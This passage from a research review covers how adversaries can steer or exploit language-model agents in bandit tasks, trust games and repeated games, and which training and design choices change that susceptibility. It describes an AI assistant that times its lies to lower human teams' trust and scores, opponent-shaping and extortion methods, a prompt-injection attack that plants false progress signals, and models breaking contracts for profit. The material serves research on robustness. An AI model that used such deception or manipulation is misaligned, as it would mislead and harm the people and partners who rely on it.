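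Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Under the profit instruction, GPT-3.5-turbo's earnings imply that it sent about 2.6 dollars a round to the receiver that returned nothing and about 4.8 to the one that returned everything, compared with 0.7 and 6.3 for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-3.5-turbo thus distinguished poorly between the worst and best possible partners, and it lost more money to the worst one than any of the other five models tested.

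With the random trustee, however, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 invested moderately more after higher repayments, as people did. But such a trustee rarely makes a long run of poor repayments. It returns nothing three times in a row in only one of 125 three-round sequences. GPT-3.5 may have responded to ordinary ups and downs but not to a lasting switch to poor repayments.

A player's initial behavior also affects the adversary's success. In the bandit task, the adversary could easily lead a rigid model to the target by making that planet the first to give gold. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 were just as rigid in the trust game, but they sent little by default, and the adversary had to pay from its own earnings to change that. Because the same rigidity helped the adversary in one game and hindered it in the other, a model's score in either task is a poor measure of how easily someone could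 manipulate it in general.

### Trusting behaviour in other and newer models

Most other studies of language models in trust games don't include a partner that tries to exploit the model's trust. In Li and colleagues' study, for example, the receivers never changed their behaviour. A receiver that returns nothing from the first round doesn't build up trust in order to abuse it. The models also saw only the average amounts sent and returned so far, which could hide a betrayal. If a sender gives 10 dollars and gets back 15 in each of five rounds, and then gets back nothing twice, the average return is still 10.7 dollars, more than the 10 it sent each round.

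The transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 show how a reasoning model might fare against a MAX adversary. In one, the model derives the one-third threshold, notes that people in experiments often return more than that, and chooses to send the full 10 dollars every round. This would expose it to a receiver that repays well at first and then stops. In another, it reasons backwards from the last round. A selfish receiver will keep everything in that round, so it has no reason to be generous in the round before, and so on back to the first. Sending nothing would protect the model completely, but it would also rule out any gain. The model also considers sending a small amount first and more if the receiver repays. The human-trained adversary exploited this behaviour by being generous early on.

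More reasoning doesn't reliably make models more or less trusting. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o in a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a common pot. The model cooperated in 96 percent of cases when it answered directly, but in only 33 percent when it first wrote out fifteen steps of reasoning. In Li and colleagues' trust game, however, asking GPT-4o-mini to think step by step made no significant difference. The public goods game had a single round, so cooperating could bring no later reward, and the model earned more by not contributing.

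Small differences in the set-up can also reverse a finding about the same model. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) queried ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard through their public websites between November 2023 and January 2024. Each model played both sender and receiver against itself, in games of one round or up to six, so no one tried to exploit it. Without instructions about its character, ChatGPT-4 showed more trust than people did, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was one of the two most cautious investors. In Ou and colleagues' study, telling a model to be selfish or unselfish had a larger effect than the choice of model or game, and the models' reactions to a partner's moves looked random rather than stable.

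*Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) raises similar doubts about DeepSeek-V3. In its investment games without prior conversation, a March 2025 version of the model offered about 75 percent of a small budget, while the version in Zhang and colleagues' study rarely sent more than half. When the budget was raised from around 10 dollars to 100,000, GPT-4o's investments fell from 79 to 71 percent and Gemini 2.0's from 58 to 33 percent, but DeepSeek-V3 invested the same share at the largest budget as at the smallest.

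Buyl and colleagues then let two copies of a model chat before the investment decision. Friendly conversation made the models much easier to persuade on unrelated questions, but it barely raised investments by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and at higher stakes it lowered DeepSeek-V3's. The trust a model expressed in a questionnaire therefore poorly predicted how much it would invest. These experiments also tested only trust, because the game ended with the model's decision and no partner took advantage of it.

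In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the partner's strategy had a very large effect on how often Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated, and these newer reasoning models tended to give it more weight than non-reasoning models did. This should help against a partner that is selfish from the start. Against a MAX adversary it could help or hurt, because a model that responds strongly to good behaviour is also easier to win over at the beginning.

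How an agent responds to betrayal depends partly on how much of the past it can see. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested open models in four games, including a trust game. Cooperation often peaked when the model saw at most about five earlier rounds. Models that saw too little history tended to forgive a betrayal, while those that saw a long history seemed slow to trust again. A ten-round game falls between these cases, so an adversary might be forgiven for one early betrayal but struggle to regain trust after several.

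*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) comes closer to testing a partner that turns bad, although it uses a different game. Agents work in a team to find a password and can pay a coin to check a puzzle themselves. The paper measures trust by how many fewer checks a model makes than it does with no memory of earlier games. With a reliable teammate, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3. In one condition, the teammate was reliable for three games and then failed twice. Opus then made 2.5 checks in the games where the teammate answered correctly, about half as many as it made without any memory of its teammates, so the early reliability still reduced its checking after two failures.

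Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed far more of their checks at the teammate after two failures in a row than after two failures spread far apart. A partner that wanted to cheat these models would therefore do better to space out its betrayals, and a trained adversary could discover this for itself. Chen's teammate failed on a fixed schedule and gained nothing from its failures. The study also confirms that refusing to trust hurts performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking almost as often with a reliable teammate as it did without memory, and it did worst in every scenario with failures. The penalty for not acting caused 99 percent of its deaths in the game.

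In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) include a partner that tries to exploit the model. In their simulation, a customer and a supplier negotiate a contract and then carry it out over several weeks. The exploiting partner, called the Rational Exploiter, breaks the contract whenever this would bring it more than keeping it, assuming the other side complies. It calculates its strategy without records of how a particular model behaves, so it lacks the adversary's main advantage. The language models themselves broke their contracts for extra profit in 16 to 90 percent of episodes when paired with cooperative partners. Direct instructions or incentives against this reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent.

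## Learned manipulation in other repeated interactions

A manipulator can do more lasting harm to an agent that trains on its own interactions than to the language models in the bandit task and the trust game, because training stores the effects in the agent's weights. Researchers call it opponent shaping when one player chooses its moves partly for their effect on what the other player learns.

### How ShapeLLM trains a manipulator

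Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted the idea to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Both players start as copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. Their prompts give the rules and payoffs of a two-player game, and they answer with a single letter. One player is a naive learner, which treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment and sees only the last round's moves. The other player is the shaper, which also sees how often each outcome has occurred so far. Training repeats these steps:

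1. The two players play an episode of 20 rounds.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the naive learner's weights to raise its earnings per episode.
3. After five episodes, the same algorithm adjusts the shaper's weights to raise its total earnings over all five.

The shaper's point total includes episodes that the naive learner plays after its weights have changed. The shaper can therefore gain overall from a move that loses points now, if the move teaches the naive learner a habit that benefits the shaper. The shaper never sees the naive learner's weights and has no model of the learner to practise on, so it trains against the naive learner directly.

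### What the shaper earned

The researchers compared each pairing with a baseline of two naive learners. They ran the shaping experiments with five random seeds and used ten for the baselines in chicken, the stag hunt and the modified prisoner's dilemma. After training, each pair played 100 games. The table shows average points per round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
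|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. Both earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Two naive learners ended up always defecting. The average scores in games with a shaper imply that the shaper defected while its victim cooperated in about 97 percent of rounds.

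A manipulator can profit, up to a point, from a partner that responds sensibly to rewards. Suppose the manipulator uses a kind of strategy that game theorists call extortion, cooperating half of the time after the partner has cooperated and never after the partner has defected. Cooperating always lowers the partner's score in the current round by 1 point, but it raises the partner's expected score in the next round by 1.5. The partner therefore does best to keep cooperating, which earns it 1.5 points a round and earns the manipulator 3.5.

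The partner can always secure at least 1 point a round by defecting. If it averages at least that much, the manipulator can average at most about 3.67. The shaper averaged 3.96, so its partner was no longer responding sensibly to the game. The partner would have earned at least ten times as much by defecting every time.

According to Garcia Segura and colleagues, the shaper cooperated often at first, then cut its cooperation sharply. For a while it cooperated just enough to keep the victim cooperating, and then it slowly stopped cooperating altogether. The victim may have failed to adjust because training can only strengthen moves that a player makes, and a player that almost always cooperates rarely finds out what defecting would earn. Similarly, the bandit agent could not find out about gold on a planet it no longer visited.

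In matching pennies, the shaper wins a point when both players show the same side of a coin and loses one when the sides differ. A player that chooses at random breaks even against any opponent. The shaper won more than 99 percent of rounds, so the victim must have become almost completely predictable.

The victim's behaviour in chicken was more reasonable. Each player swerves or goes straight, and both lose 5 points if neither swerves. If only one swerves, it earns 1 and the other earns 3. The shaper stopped swerving early in training, so the victim's best reply was to swerve. Two naive learners also settled on one player swerving, but which one varied between runs.

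### How firm the result is

The letters used to label the moves affect how often a language model cooperates at first, so the researchers picked letters that made the victim initially cooperate about 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. The shaper still earned between 3.95 and 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt gave the payoffs as a table, the shaper's average fell to 3.50 and the victim's rose to 0.53. When the prompt listed the moves in reverse order, both players began by choosing the same move almost every time, and in some runs of the prisoner's dilemma and chicken they never changed. The attack worked in most of these runs once the researchers added an incentive to explore.

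The shaper also had more information than its victim. To test whether this explained its success, the researchers gave one naive learner a count of the outcomes in the current episode. The count didn't help the learner in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the learner usually beat its opponent when the opponent's moves were labeled with one pair of letters but always lost with another pair, so the starting habits mattered more than the count.

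This test does not show which part of ShapeLLM produced the result. The shaper kept its counts across episodes and trained on its total reward over five episodes. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, its learning rate was also a tenth of the victim's. A slow learner may have an advantage because it changes its strategy little while a fast one adapts to it. This explanation is less likely for matching pennies, where the shaper had the higher learning rate.

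The method can also help the other player. In the stag hunt, two players who hunt a stag together earn 4 points each, but a player who hunts one alone earns nothing. Hunting a hare is safer and earns 1 or 3. Nine out of ten baseline runs ended with both players hunting hares, while every run with a shaper ended with both hunting stags. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, and its opponent earned almost three times as much as in the baseline. As with the MAX and FAIR trustees, the training reward determined whether the other player lost or gained.

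These results all come from one small model playing games with two moves. The shaper was also the victim's only partner, so it influenced every round the victim trained on. If a deployed model trained on interactions with many users, any one user would have a much smaller part in its training.

### Extortion without changing the weights

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that extortion can work on a player whose weights stay fixed. The experiments used small sequence models rather than language models. One model learned to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma against many simple opponents, whose chance of cooperating depended only on the previous round. The model wasn't told which opponent it was facing, so it had to infer this from the history and adjust its play within the game.

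The researchers then froze this model and trained a new player only against it. The new player learned to push the frozen model into cooperating on unequal terms and took a larger share of the rewards. This setup is closer to the bandit attack than ShapeLLM is, because the victim adapts only to the history of the game. But the frozen model was exploitable because it adjusted readily, whereas GPT-4 was easy to steer in the bandit task because it rarely changed planets.

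When Weis and colleagues trained two extorting players against each other, both became more cooperative. Players that trained from the start on a mixture of simple opponents and other learners also ended up cooperating. These players defected instead if the researchers told them which opponent they faced or left out the simple opponents.

Exploitation can also develop when nobody sets out to build an adversary. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open language models to maximise their own rewards in three two-player games. In one game, the players exchange messages and then propose how to divide some coins. The models became greedy in all three games, and such agents could exploit gpt-oss-120b, which was too cooperative at low reasoning effort. The greedy agents controlled only their own moves and messages,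 and their training method did not model how a partner learns.

The researchers also trained agents with Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping. A move's advantage is how much better it turns out than expected. Ordinary training strengthens a move according to the agent's own advantage, *A*₁. Leaving out the discounts for time, Advantage Alignment uses

*A*₁ + *β* × *A*₂ × (sum of the agent's own earlier advantages)

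where *A*₂ is the partner's advantage and *β* sets the weight of the added term. If the agent has been doing well, training also favours moves that help the partner. If it has been doing badly, training favours moves that hurt the partner. The resulting agents cooperated but punished greedy players. When Piche and colleagues froze one and trained a self-interested agent against it, the self-interested agent learned to cooperate instead of exploiting it.

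### An assistant that chooses when to lie

The adversary in *Learning to Lie* is an AI assistant on a trivia team. Twenty-five teams of three university students each played 25 rounds. In each round, the students answered a question individually, saw the assistant's answer and discussed it. Each student then divided influence points among the three students and the assistant. The team's score was the number of points that went to members with the right answer. The students learned the right answer at the end of each round.

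For the first ten rounds, the assistant answered honestly with 75 percent accuracy. In the other 15, it could lie by supporting the student who had been most accurate so far, when that student was wrong. Such a lie could draw points away from the right answer, but the students would trust the assistant less once they saw the result. When all three students were right, the assistant also gave the right answer, which helped maintain its reputation.

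The assistant used one of two models to predict how much trust a lie would cost. The simpler model came from psychology and counted a team member's right answers, *s*, and wrong answers, *f*. Its average trust in that member, before rescaling so that each student's trust adds up to 1, is

(1 + *as*) / (2 + *as* + *bf*)

where *a* and *b* measure how strongly people react to right and wrong answers. If both are 1, an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones has a trust of 0.75. One lie lowers this to 0.69. If people react more strongly to errors, a lie costs more. The researchers estimated these sensitivities after the tenth round.

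The other model was a small neural network trained on data from earlier games. It predicted how students would divide their points, based on who was right in the current round and how accurate each member had been in the previous five rounds. The assistant then chose whether to tell the truth or lie by calculating the likely effects over several rounds.

The 13 teams that faced the assistant with the neural network scored significantly lower during the attack than before it (p < 0.01). The 12 teams that faced the simpler version also scored lower, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The students gave the assistant fewer points as its errors accumulated, but they didn't learn to rely more on their best teammate. The early version of the study emphasized that the neural network predicted trust better, while the 2026 published abstract of *Learning to Lie* says the psychological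 model did almost as well.

Harder questions probably did not cause the drop. Across 375 questions, the number that 15 teams would answer, average accuracy was about 42 percent before the attack and 45 percent during it. But any assistant that makes more mistakes can lower a team's score. The researchers did not include an assistant that lied equally often at random times, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from timing the lies well.

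Four language models then took over dividing the points in replays of the same games. They received the answers, the students' chat, a record of who had been right and a warning that a teammate might be malicious. Over all 25 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than the students, while GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini scored slightly lower. GPT-4o-mini did about as well with only the last three rounds of the record as with all of it, but it did noticeably better with the chat than without it.

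The attack significantly lowered every model's score, although the assistant had planned its lies to mislead people. In contrast, Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries lost most of their effect against a type of player they hadn't trained for. The trivia attack may have worked on models too because a wrong answer from a previously reliable assistant misleads almost any sensible judge. The two reasoning models were more vulnerable, but they also had further to fall because they scored higher than the other models and the students before the attack.

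### What each adversary controls and knows

Misleading feedback can also disrupt longer tasks, in which an agent has to decide when it has finished. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a form of prompt injection, planting false progress signals in material that eight tool-using agents read. On average, the agents took 3.57 times as many steps as normal. Tasks whose results the agent could check objectively were less vulnerable.

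| Adversary | What it controls | What it knows about the victim | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' bandit adversary | When each option gives a reward, within a budget | Records of ordinary play, and every choice in the current game | The history in the prompt |
| Shaper in Garcia Segura and colleagues | Its own moves | The victim's moves before and after changes to its weights | The victim's weights |
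| Extorting player in Weis and colleagues | Its own moves | The frozen victim's responses in many training games, and its moves in the current one | The history of the game |
| Assistant in *Learning to Lie* | Whether to give a right or a wrong answer | A model of how people's trust changes, and who has been right so far | The students' trust, or a language model's prompt |
| Attacker in Xu and colleagues | Some of the text the agent reads | The type of task, and tendencies found by testing the agent beforehand | The contents of the prompt |

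The bandit adversary is the only one in the table that sets rewards directly. The shaper and the extorting player can reward a victim only by choosing moves that also affect their own earnings. The trivia assistant has no fixed budget, but each lie the team discovers makes the next one less effective.

The bandit adversary also benefits from hiding the reward the other option would have given. The attacks in the prisoner's dilemma and the trivia game succeeded without this advantage. Players in the prisoner's dilemma saw each other's moves and could see the payoffs, and students in the trivia game learned the right answer after every round. Full feedback about each round is therefore not enough to protect a victim.

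An adversary with a model of the learner can make its mistakes in simulation, but the shaper has to make them while playing against the victim itself. This takes thousands of rounds, during which an operator could notice the victim's earnings falling.

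## Which training and design choices change susceptibility

The four models in the bandit attack followed the adversary to very different degrees. Knowing why would help developers, who decide how to train a model, whether it reasons before answering, how to word its prompt and what software to run it in. There is very little direct evidence from changing one of these choices and measuring how far an attack then moves the agent. Most studies measure how one of these choices affects exploration or switching in games without an adversary. This evidence is indirect, because it applies to steering only if the attack relies on the behavior that changed.

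### Evidence from actual attacks

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 chose the target on 68 percent of trials and GPT-4 on 93 percent. This is direct evidence that models differ in susceptibility, but these two differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one training or design choice.

The ShapeLLM experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues came closer to isolating a single feature. Presenting the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in a table reduced the shaper's advantage, which is direct evidence that layout can matter. However, the shaper and the victim were copies of the same small model, so the table may have made the shaper worse at manipulation without making the victim any less susceptible.

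The trivia game in *Learning to Lie* provides direct evidence about how reasoning affects susceptibility. The lying assistant lowered reasoning models' scores more than other models' scores, although the reasoning models also had higher scores to lose.

### Training on bandit games

An obvious way to improve an agent's choices is to train it on many bandit games. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Each game had five arms. Before each choice, the model received the number of times it had tried each arm and that arm's average reward, then wrote out its reasoning.

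For comparison and as a teacher, the researchers used the Upper Confidence Bound rule (UCB), a standard bandit algorithm. It gives each arm a score and picks the highest:

score = average reward + *C* × √(ln *t* / *N*)

Here *t* is the trial number, *N* is how often the player has chosen that arm, and *C* is a constant set to 0.5. The second term is a bonus for arms the player knows little about. Because *t* keeps growing, the bonus for a neglected arm slowly rises until the player tries it again.

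One version of the model learned by imitation, from 32,000 of UCB's decisions with the calculations written out. The other versions learned by reinforcement learning. The researchers rewarded one version with the game's own payouts and another for agreeing with UCB. A further version received a reward based on regret:

training reward = (mean of chosen arm − mean of worst arm) / (mean of best arm − mean of worst arm)

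This gives 1 for the best arm and 0 for the worst, regardless of the individual payout. It requires the arms' true means, which the researchers knew because they created the games.

The table shows results for the larger model over 64 test games of 300 trials, six times as long as the training games. The greedy rule in the last row always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far.

| | Average reward per trial | Choices of the best arm | Choices of the leading arm | Games without the best arm from trial 150 on |
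|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0 of 64 |
| Imitation of UCB | 1.05 | 81% | 96% | 4 of 64 |
| Rewarded with payouts | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 3 of 64 |
| Rewarded for low regret | 1.01 | 81% | 96% | 4 of 64 |
| Rewarded for agreeing with UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 6 of 64 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 3 of 64 |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 16 of 64 |

Training raised the average reward by 28 to 33 percent, and the gains held in games much longer than those used in training. They mostly carried over between games with continuous rewards and games with yes-or-no rewards. The exception was a model trained to imitate UCB on yes-or-no rewards. It made calculation errors with negative rewards, which were absent from its training, and its choices often didn't follow its own calculations.

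The regret-based reward made training more efficient when payouts were noisy, but the final average was no higher than with ordinary payouts. The smaller model did not improve with it and needed UCB as a teacher. Sanxing Chen and colleagues note that Schmied and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on bandits in 2025, and got positive results that were weaker than those from imitation.

The trained models earned more mainly because they exploited better. They chose the leading arm on more than 90 percent of trials, compared with 65 percent before training. In a typical game they chose the best arm either almost always or almost never, much like the stubborn runs in the planet tasks. The last column is consistent with this, but it rests on a handful of games, and the difference between their six failures and UCB's three could easily be chance.

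### Why higher rewards could mean easier steering

The model that learned by agreeing with UCB ended up with a different rule from its teacher's. In games with yes-or-no rewards, its written reasoning settled on this score:

score = average reward + *C* / √*N*

The bonus no longer depends on the trial number, so it never grows for a neglected arm. If an arm looks bad after a few tries, the player can abandon it for good. Sanxing Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the behavior of the teacher, UCB, which nearly always picks the leading arm late in a game. A student can therefore match most of the teacher's decisions without learning when to explore.

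Suppose the adversary in the two-planet task follows the schedule worked through earlier, with five early rewards on X and the other 20 spread over the last 90 trials. UCB and the student's rule are both fully predictable, so the adversary can also calculate when the agent will visit Y and leave both planets empty on those trials. With *C* at 0.5, an agent following UCB visits Y eight times, for a target rate of 92 percent, while one following the student's rule visits Y three times, for a target rate of 97 percent.

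Even UCB, the textbook rule, would therefore be about as easy to steer as GPT-4 was. It keeps checking the other planet, but the adversary can predict when. UCB's usual guarantees assume that each arm's chance of reward stays fixed, so they don't apply here.

Training for low regret would not correct this weakness. Complete steering causes no regret under equal budgets, so a fully steered model would earn the same regret-based reward as one that played perfectly. Training on games without manipulated feedback also teaches a model to treat early rewards as good evidence, which the adversary exploits.

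The untrained model might be harder for an adversary to keep on a target arm because it chose the leading arm on only about two thirds of trials, but it also earned about a quarter less than the best trained versions. All of this evidence is indirect, because nobody has trained an adversary against a model before and after bandit training. That experiment would need only small open models.

### Reasoning before each choice

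All of the Qwen models reasoned before choosing, so we can't isolate the effect of reasoning from their results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that ran the attacks, compared models with and without reasoning in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 either to answer at once or to "think out loud" first. For o3-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which have built-in reasoning, they kept the prompt the same and varied the amount of reasoning.

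The models played two games that people had played in earlier experiments. One had two arms with fixed average rewards and lasted 10 rounds. The other had four arms whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds. To describe the choices, Ziyuan Zhang and colleagues used a softmax rule with two additions:

P(choose an arm) is proportional to e^(*τ*(*V* + *φS* + *ρR*))

*V* is the arm's estimated value and *τ* the inverse temperature, as before. *S* measures the player's uncertainty about the arm, and *R* is 1 if the player chose that arm last time and 0 otherwise. A high *φ* means directed exploration, in which the player seeks out arms it is unsure about. A low *τ* means random exploration. *ρ*, which the fits to the planet tasks did not include, measures the habit of repeating choices.

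In the two-armed game, thinking out loud increased directed exploration and reduced random exploration in all three basic models. More reasoning generally had similar effects in the models with built-in reasoning. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini explored less randomly and sought out uncertain arms more than people did. Changing the sampling temperature had no systematic effect.

Reasoning changed how the models explored much more than how often they exploited the leading arm. GPT-4o-mini chose that arm on 90 percent of rounds without reasoning and 92 percent with it, while DeepSeek-V3 went from 91 to 90 percent. Gemini-2.5-Flash was an exception, rising from 84 to 91 percent. People chose the leading arm on 89 percent of rounds.

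The drifting game is a better guide to behavior under attack, because an arm's past rewards are less reliable evidence of its next reward. Reasoning substantially reduced regret in this game and brought Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 close to people, who did best, but it did not produce effective directed exploration. For the basic Gemini and DeepSeek models, *φ* rose but stayed negative, so they still tended to avoid arms they were unsure about.

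Under the fitted rule, a player's uncertainty about an unvisited arm stays the same if rewards are fixed, but grows with every trial away if rewards can drift. An agent under attack should therefore become more and more inclined to return to the planet it has stopped visiting, but reasoning failed to produce this kind of exploration. The decline in random exploration could even help the adversary, which can hide rewards better when the agent's visits to Y are easier to predict.

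Another measure in the same study tracks how quickly exploration fades as a player gains experience. The ideal value is 0.5, and players that explore too much score lower. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash were close to 0, and reasoning moved Gemini-2.5-Flash from 0.29 to 0.39. o3-mini scored above 0.5 because it settled too early on whichever arm was ahead. If the adversary exploits early commitment, o3-mini would be the easiest of these models to steer, despite its reasoning. This prediction rests on indirect evidence, since the study's games had no adversary.

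### Holding firm against argument

Reasoning models are somewhat better at resisting a different kind of attack, in which someone presses the model over several turns to give up an answer it has already given. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that eight of nine reasoning models held to their answers more consistently than GPT-4o. The effect sizes were modest, ranging from 0.12 to 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.40 means that a randomly picked score from the reasoning model is higher than one from GPT-4o about 61 percent of the time.

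This is direct evidence about pressure through argument but only indirect evidence about manipulated rewards, where the effect may even be reversed. The researchers hypothesized that working through a problem anchors a model to its conclusion. Anchoring protects a correct answer, but in the bandit task the agent is already choosing the adversary's target, and anchoring would help keep it there.

### What the options are called

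Unlike Planets X and Y, suppliers, products and web services have names that reveal something about their value, or appear to. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) measured the effect of names by giving models three options that paid about 75, 50 and 25 points. In the simplest condition the payouts never varied, so trying an option once revealed its exact value.

Some options had random strings of characters as names. Others had ranks ("Highest", "Intermediate", "Lowest"), flattering or unflattering adjectives, or descriptions such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert". The names were helpful when the best option had the best-sounding one and misleading when the worst option had it. The table shows regret in a farming story, from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst. Choosing at random would give 0.50.

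| | Random strings | Ranks, helpful | Ranks, misleading | Descriptions, helpful | Descriptions, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

UCB, which ignores names, scored 0.15. Misleading names made OLMo choose the worst option almost every time, although trying either alternative once would have revealed a better one. The misleading names hardly affected Gemini in this scenario, but in a harder clothes-recommendation task, misleading descriptions raised its regret to 0.56. Austin and colleagues ran only ten games per condition, so small differences in the table mean little.

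In the two-equation learning model, an attractive name would act like a high starting value. The example agent from the bandit attack has a learning rate of 0.2 and an inverse temperature of 8. If Y's name gives it a starting value of 0.5 while X starts at 0, the agent will make about six unrewarded visits to Y before it first tries X, compared with one without the name. The adversary would lose only about five trials out of a hundred, so a name would need a stronger or more lasting effect to stop the attack. A favourable name on the target would help the adversary from the first trial, and sellers often choose their own product names.

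This evidence is indirect because the payouts did not respond to the agent. It matters in practice because a manipulator might control both the name and the ratings.

### How the rewards look

The sign of the reward also affected exploration. Austin and colleagues lowered the average payouts to −25, −50 and −75 without changing the gaps between the options. The models relied less on the names and explored considerably more, unless they had already been trying every option.

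The researchers tested the effect of the reward's sign separately by forcing the first choice and setting its reward to values between −2 and 2. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to try another option when that reward was negative. Gemini showed this effect only in the clothing task with descriptive names. The size of the reward had no clear effect.

In the bandit attack, an unrewarded visit appears as "nothing", and the most rigid models choose the same planet again afterward. A designer could subtract the same amount from every reward so that an unrewarded visit appears as a loss. This would not change which planet is better, but it might make the agent leave X more often, because X is unrewarded on three quarters of trials under the budget.

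The planet tasks only weakly support this idea. Gemini-3-Flash left far more often after losing coins than Gemini-2.5 did after finding nothing on equal planets. But the two studies used different models and different reward patterns, and DeepSeek barely switched in either. If the task lets the adversary assign negative rewards, it could also use them to drive the agent away from Y.

### Instructions and automatic prompt search

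Austin and colleagues tried to correct the models' bias with extra instructions. Warning the models that names might be misleading led them to try slightly more options, and adding "Make sure to explore" had a much larger effect. Both instructions usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful, though the size of the effect varied widely between models and stories. This is indirect evidence for including an instruction to explore, though it may raise regret in honest conditions. The adversary could respond by spending more of its budget on X, and nobody has tested whether that would be enough.

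Software can also search for better instructions automatically. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Prompt Optimization for LLM-Based Sequential Decision Making*, describe a method called EXPO. A language model first rewrites the task description and the instruction in many ways. After each of the agent's choices, a small neural network estimates how well every combination would have scored. EXPO then draws the next prompt at random, with a probability proportional to

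e^(*η* × total estimated score so far)

The parameter *η* works like an inverse temperature, so a high value concentrates selection on the best-scoring prompts. In games with GPT-4-Turbo, the method lowered regret on both an easy and a hard bandit problem, whichever of two hand-written prompts it started from. Kong and colleagues did not measure switching or include an adversary that steered the agent, so this is again indirect evidence about susceptibility.

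The prompt search could make the agent harder or easier to steer. A prompt that keeps changing would make the agent harder to predict for a learner model trained on one fixed prompt. But the search learns from the same rewards as the agent. If the adversary rewards X while a certain prompt is in use, the search will attribute the rewards to that prompt, and the adversary could influence the agent's instructions as well as its choices.

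Better wording can do little if the attacker can alter the prompt. *Beyond Numeric Rewards* (2024) analyses this case in a dueling bandit, where the agent picks two arms in each round and learns only which one won. The proof assumes that an agent given manipulated prompts does no worse than picking pairs at random. With *K* arms, an agent that picks at random includes the best arm with probability 2/*K*, or 40 percent for five arms, and its regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds. This result is a theorem, not a measurement of model behaviour, and its assumption may be too optimistic. Under the bandit attack, GPT-4 chose Y on 7 percent of trials, far below the 50 percent expected from random choice.

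### The software around the agent

Agents that use software tools also choose repeatedly among options, and the tools' descriptions affect how many they try. Ye tested this in the July 2026 study in which the group of tools that worked changed without notice. One version described the groups as rival providers that could each do the whole job, while the other described each group as supplying a different part of the information.

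The agents used fewer groups per turn with the rival descriptions in 53 of 64 matched pairs of runs. In a cloud-storage task with five groups, GPT-5.5 went from using all five to 1.15 on average. Using fewer groups helped only when the agent settled on the right one. In the same task, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite went from 3.5 groups to 1.2 but settled on one that did not work.

An agent that calls several groups at once can see which of them work. In the bandit task, parallel calls would expose the adversary's manipulation by showing the agent that each planet had 25 rewards. Such calls take time and cost money, and they are impossible when the agent can place only one order.

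Past experience also affected the agents' choices. After the change at turn 40, all four models sent the smallest share of their calls to the working group when that group had never worked before. For MiMo-V2.5, the share was 17 percent, compared with 82 percent when the group had worked at the start. The bandit adversary puts Y in a similar position by withholding its early rewards. An agent that rarely tries options that have never worked would be slow to detect that Y had begun to give rewards.

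The instruction to switch groups after a failure helped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It suits tools that either work or fail, but it would make a bandit agent easy to steer. Ye proposes making the tools' reliability random in future tests, so that no single outcome reveals a change. Those tests would be more like the bandit task, but they would still be indirect evidence unless someone chose the failures to steer the agent.

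### The evidence by feature

The table lists the likely direction of each choice's effect on how easily rewards can steer an agent. For rows marked as indirect, that direction is inferred from how the attack works.

| Feature | Measured effect | Evidence | Likely direction for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Target rates from 68% to 95% under attack | Direct | Depends on the model; cause unknown |
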